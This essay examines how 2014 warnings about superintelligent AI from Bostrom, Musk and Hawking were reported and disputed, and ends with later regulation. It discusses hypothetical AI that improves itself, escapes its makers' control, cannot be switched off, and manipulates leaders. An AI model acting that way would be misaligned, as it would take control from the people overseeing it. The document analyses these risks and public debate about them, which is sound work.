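A researcher who helped Martin with the feature had mentioned the paperclips in conversation as a toy example of how a trivial goal could have terrible results, and he was dismayed to find them presented as something the centre literally feared. He had also sent Martin a list of catastrophes, warning that they were worst cases with perhaps a 1% chance each, and he felt that the feature had dropped most of his qualifications. But he thought Price and Tallinn's explanations of AI came across well. Martin made the paperclip example easier to picture by having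 the machine turn America into paperclips, and admitted that he still found the idea difficult. Readers probably remembered the image more easily than the reasoning, especially if they only saw the headline.

### What the longer reviews disputed

Most of the academic reviewers' doubts concerned how quickly AI would improve. Brundage quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that "intelligence" was just a name for being good at many mental tasks. If it consists of many separate skills, no single improvement would raise them all, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The best reply is that an AI able to do research could work on all those skills at once. The language models of the 2020s offer some support to each side, since a single training run improves them at many different tasks, but the leading companies have stayed close to one another.

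Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book chapter by chapter, questioned the crossover point. She found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster, which is hard to reconcile with a formula in which more effort means faster progress. Bostrom could answer that money is a poor measure of effort. Doubling a budget doesn't double the number of good researchers, while a company with a capable AI researcher could run more copies of it. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much difference the copies would make.

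Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, suggested that intelligence might reach a limit because problems become exponentially more complex. This could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. Computers might then become as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge, and no cleverer. But it would be quite a coincidence if the limit were exactly at the human level. Even a machine no cleverer than a person could be formidable if it ran a thousand times faster, a possibility that Thorn takes from Bostrom's third chapter.

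Thorn's own objection, which strengthens Bostrom's worry, was that Bostrom had made one part of the task look too easy. A safe machine needs accurate beliefs as well as good goals. Bostrom assumed it would start with some probabilities and update them as evidence arrived, and he relied on mathematical results showing that machines with modestly different starting probabilities will agree if they get enough evidence. Thorn pointed out that this doesn't settle what the machine should count as evidence. The problem is limited because a badly deluded machine would probably be too incompetent to take over the world, but a machine with subtler delusions might not be.

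Brundage's main complaint was about policy. Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but he gave little guidance on which technologies were which or how to do this. Bostrom also wanted rival AI projects to cooperate, but he didn't explain how to persuade competing companies to invest in one another. Brundage attributed these gaps to the difficulty of the subject and still thought the book was the best work on it so far. He also noted that AI already affected billions of people, so there was a case for governing it more democratically whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

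## How the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were reported

Bostrom made his argument in a book, but Musk and Hawking mostly gave their warnings in a few spoken sentences when answering questions, and many readers probably saw only the headline. The first warning of the year was an exception, because Hawking and three other scientists wrote it as an article.

### Four scientists and a film

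Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (2014) in the Independent, a rival of the Guardian, while *Transcendence* was in cinemas. In the article, which Nerlich dates to 1 May 2014, they wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, though tempting, might be "our worst mistake in history".

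They warned that armies might soon have weapons that choose their own targets. Later, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great upheaval. Further ahead, machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people couldn't understand. They pointed out that no law of physics rules out an arrangement of particles that computes better than a human brain, so such machines are possible, though this gives no idea when they might arrive. They also cited the mathematician Irving Good, who realised in 1965 that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design.

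Their main complaint was a lack of preparation. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, we wouldn't just promise to leave the lights on, yet the world was treating AI in roughly that way. They found little serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes. One of these was CSER, the Cambridge centre that the Guardian wrote about in August. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* notes that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to the centre, but the biographical notes under their article don't mention this.

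The Independent credited only Hawking in its headline. He was the most famous of the four, but the AI researcher among them was Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The other three were physicists. Jones lists no Guardian report of the article. His search may have missed one, or the Guardian may have ignored a comment piece in a rival paper.

### Musk on CNBC and at MIT

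In his June remarks, Musk mostly explained his investments. He told the American business channel CNBC that he had put money into Vicarious, a startup that wanted to build human-level intelligence, because he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on". He saw "potentially a dangerous outcome". According to BGR, a technology site, he then said that the people who built the AI in *The Terminator* hadn't expected it to turn out as it did. "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition," he added, quoting Monty Python. Entrepreneur reported that he had also invested in DeepMind, and that he wasn't looking for a financial return.

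Alex Hern's Guardian report of 18 June had the headline "Elon Musk says he invested in DeepMind over 'Terminator' fears". The headline emphasises the British company and gets Musk's motive roughly right, though "fears" is stronger than wanting to keep an eye on something. But Musk had mentioned the film to make a point about accidents, and the headline is more likely to make readers imagine a killer robot than an engineer's mistake.

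By early October Musk was giving more of an argument. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, quotes him worrying about a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function" is bad for humanity. Recursive self-improvement is the process behind an intelligence explosion, and a utility function is a formal statement of a machine's goals. The quote comes close to stating Bostrom's argument in one sentence. None of the Guardian headlines that Jones lists for October refers to it.

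The remark that did make a Guardian headline came on 24 October, at a centenary event for the aeronautics and astronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Silicon Republic, Musk had been on stage for more than an hour when someone in the audience asked about AI. He said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", to make sure people didn't do something very foolish. He then said that with AI "we're summoning the demon".

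He immediately explained that, in the stories, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. Musk's point was that people are overconfident about their ability to control AI, whether or not the machine is evil. The questioner joked that no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be going to Mars. Musk replied that HAL was "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. Live Science adds that he then had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself because he was still thinking about AI.

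Samuel Gibbs's Guardian report ran on 27 October under the headline "Elon Musk: artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat", which left out Musk's "probably" and the fact that he was guessing. Other headlines used his demon comparison, including Time magazine's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) and the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. The Guardian's headline was more sober, but none of these headlines mentions regulation, the only thing in Musk's answer that a government could have acted on.

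### Hawking's interview with the BBC

Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. By December 2014 he was using a new Intel system, with software from the British company Swiftkey that learned how he thought and suggested the next word. In the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, the interviewer explains that the question about AI arose from Swiftkey's work.

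Hawking said that the primitive forms of AI already in existence had "proved very useful", then warned that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, keeps "could" but omits "full". Without that word, he seems to be warning about the kind of software that was helping him speak. Like that software, the language models behind today's chatbots work by predicting what comes next in a text, so the distinction between the two kinds of AI has since become less clear.

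His argument took two sentences. Full AI "would take off on its own", improving its own design faster and faster. Because people evolve slowly, they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". He left several premises undefended:

- **A machine that matches people can redesign itself.** People haven't managed to redesign their own brains. Software is easier to edit, but Hawking didn't say so.
- **Each improvement speeds up the next.** Improvements might instead get harder to find, a possibility that Bostrom's formula allows for.
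- **Nobody would stop it.** "On its own" assumes that the machine's makers couldn't switch it off, or wouldn't want to.
- **Humans can only keep up by evolving.** They also invent tools and change their laws, both of which are much faster, and Kurzweil expected them to merge with the machines.
- **Falling behind means the end.** Many species survive alongside cleverer ones. To get from being outpaced to being wiped out, the argument needs some account of what the machine would want.

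It would be unfair to expect all this from a short spoken answer. The May article had at least argued that such machines were physically possible. But people who only read about the interview got the conclusion without most of the reasons for it. Bostrom tries to supply the last of the missing reasons with his argument about goals.

### How other researchers replied

The BBC balanced Hawking's warning with the views of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help to solve many of the world's problems. The BBC presented him as the optimist, but he and Hawking disagreed more about how likely a disaster was than about whether one was possible. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and couldn't rule out that it would ignore or destroy us.

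Several researchers replied that full AI was a long way off. Ben Medlock, Swiftkey's co-founder, welcomed Hawking's intervention but advised taking any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a follow-up for the news agency AFP, quotes Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds. Cohn thought full AI wouldn't happen in his lifetime, because robots lacked the common sense to cope with noisy, cluttered places. The article also quotes Stuart Armstrong, who noted in a book that people had been predicting AI "in the next 15 to 25 years" since 1956. Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, was evidently worried about AI despite his doubts about dates. Such doubts don't refute Hawking either, since he gave no date in the remarks that the BBC and AFP quoted.

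Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, objected more directly, telling AFP that Hawking had "no evidence" that technology would develop separately from humans. That was true in 2014, though it's hard to see what evidence anyone could have had about a kind of machine that didn't exist. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, said that evolution had given humans a drive to survive, which would be very difficult to build into a machine, though nobody would need to build it in if Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is right.

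AFP also found support for Hawking from Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist in Lausanne, who said she had been "saying the same thing for years" and was pleased to hear it from a scientist in one of the hard sciences. Bostrom was more measured than the headlines, saying that the threat wasn't immediate but that there would be "significant existential risks" when machines eventually overtook us.

Mark Bishop's *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, published in New Scientist (Bishop, 2014), was the most thorough reply. It gave three reasons why computers would never reproduce the whole human mind. The first is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program answers questions about Chinese stories correctly without understanding any of them. The second is Bishop's own argument, called Dancing with Pixies. He argues that if running a program could make a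 robot conscious, then consciousness must be everywhere, even in a cup of tea, and that anyone who finds this absurd should also reject the idea of conscious machines. The third is Roger Penrose's claim that mathematicians see the truth of some proofs in a way that no computer program could copy.

Even if the first two arguments are right, they do little to weaken Hawking's. A machine doesn't have to understand or feel anything to outcompete people, as long as it can improve itself. Penrose's claim does concern ability, but it is much less convincing now that AI systems prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. A defender could say that the machine still doesn't *see* that its proof is true, but then the argument no longer limits what the machine can do.

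Bishop, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, himself feared that badly designed autonomous weapons, set against each other, could very quickly turn a tense situation into a catastrophe. He called this "artificial stupidity" and thought it could threaten humanity even if no machine became cleverer than us. The disagreement is smaller than his title suggests, since the article Hawking co-wrote in May had put autonomous weapons first among its dangers.

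### On the side of the angels

Only one Guardian article on Jones's list clearly came out of the BBC interview, the 3 December comment piece "Why we must not stall technological progress, despite its threat to humanity". Its author later posted an amended version as *Should we fear the technological singularity?* The comment piece opens with the question of whether wanting a new phone for Christmas could lead to human extermination.

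The author thought a runaway AI was probably unlikely, but wanted people to estimate the risk and plan for it because the consequences would be so great. The author also doubted whether a machine could have drives of its own without a body or consciousness. If a machine did become conscious, people would have duties towards it. In the meantime, AI could do harm through uses such as military drones, or do good by making people healthier and societies more sustainable.

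The article describes the good uses as "on the side of the angels", and returns to that idiom at the end, when it tells readers to listen to both camps but "proceed serenely with the angels". Jones quotes the closing phrase as religious language, and says that such language makes people in the field look like "charlatans or zealots". But in context the phrase means something like "carry on, and use the technology well". As far as Jones's list records, the Guardian's response to Hawking was therefore a fairly balanced article that took the danger seriously and argued against panic.

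### Did fame stand in for expertise?

Vassilis Galanos, a social scientist, has made the strongest complaint about these warnings. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces public statements from 2014 to 2018 that AI is an existential threat, and follows their influence into British, American and EU policy documents. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", people with real standing in one field who pronounce on another, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes Hawking and Musk as having "little to no AI programming knowledge".

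Russell is the obvious counterexample. AI researchers also appeared in the press within days of Hawking's BBC interview, though mostly to comment on what he had said. It also isn't clear that programming is the relevant skill, because someone who can build a good image classifier may have no special insight into how a machine cleverer than its makers would behave.

Specialists did not dismiss the basic premise either. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected that machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human sometime this century, but thought it very difficult to say when.

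Still, Galanos has a point about whom the press listened to. The Independent's headline gave the physicist more prominence than the AI researcher. Jones quotes "we are summoning the demon", which he found in the Sydney Morning Herald, and attributes it to "one expert", who must be Musk, a maker of cars and rockets.

Musk remained prominent in later coverage of AI. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and colleagues for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, analysed 760 articles about AI published over eight months by six British outlets, including the Guardian, and found that nearly 12% mentioned Musk. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The 12% figure is only loose evidence about 2014, and some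 of those articles were presumably about Tesla's cars and contained no warning. Quoting more academics might not have added many more voices. The institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* found that ten of the 150 most-cited AI academics received over 70% of the group's news mentions.

The warnings also weren't independent, because they came from one small circle. CSER, the Cambridge centre, noted in October that Musk had joined its advisory board several months earlier, and Hawking, Russell and Tegmark advised it too. Someone who read about Hawking in May, the centre in August, Musk in October and Hawking again in December might have thought that several people had reached the same conclusion separately. Each of them may still have had good reasons for it.

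### Regulation and self-improving AI since 2014

Musk has got some of the oversight he asked for. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require these reports within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

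International oversight is much weaker. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

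Part of Hawking's prediction has also begun to come true. The AI Futures Project based its November 2026 forecasts mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. That is evidence that AI helps people build better AI, but not that the speed-up will keep growing or that AI can "take off on its own". On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office published the warning as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

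In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. If they're right, the human slowness that Hawking saw as our fatal weakness will also slow AI's effects on the world.
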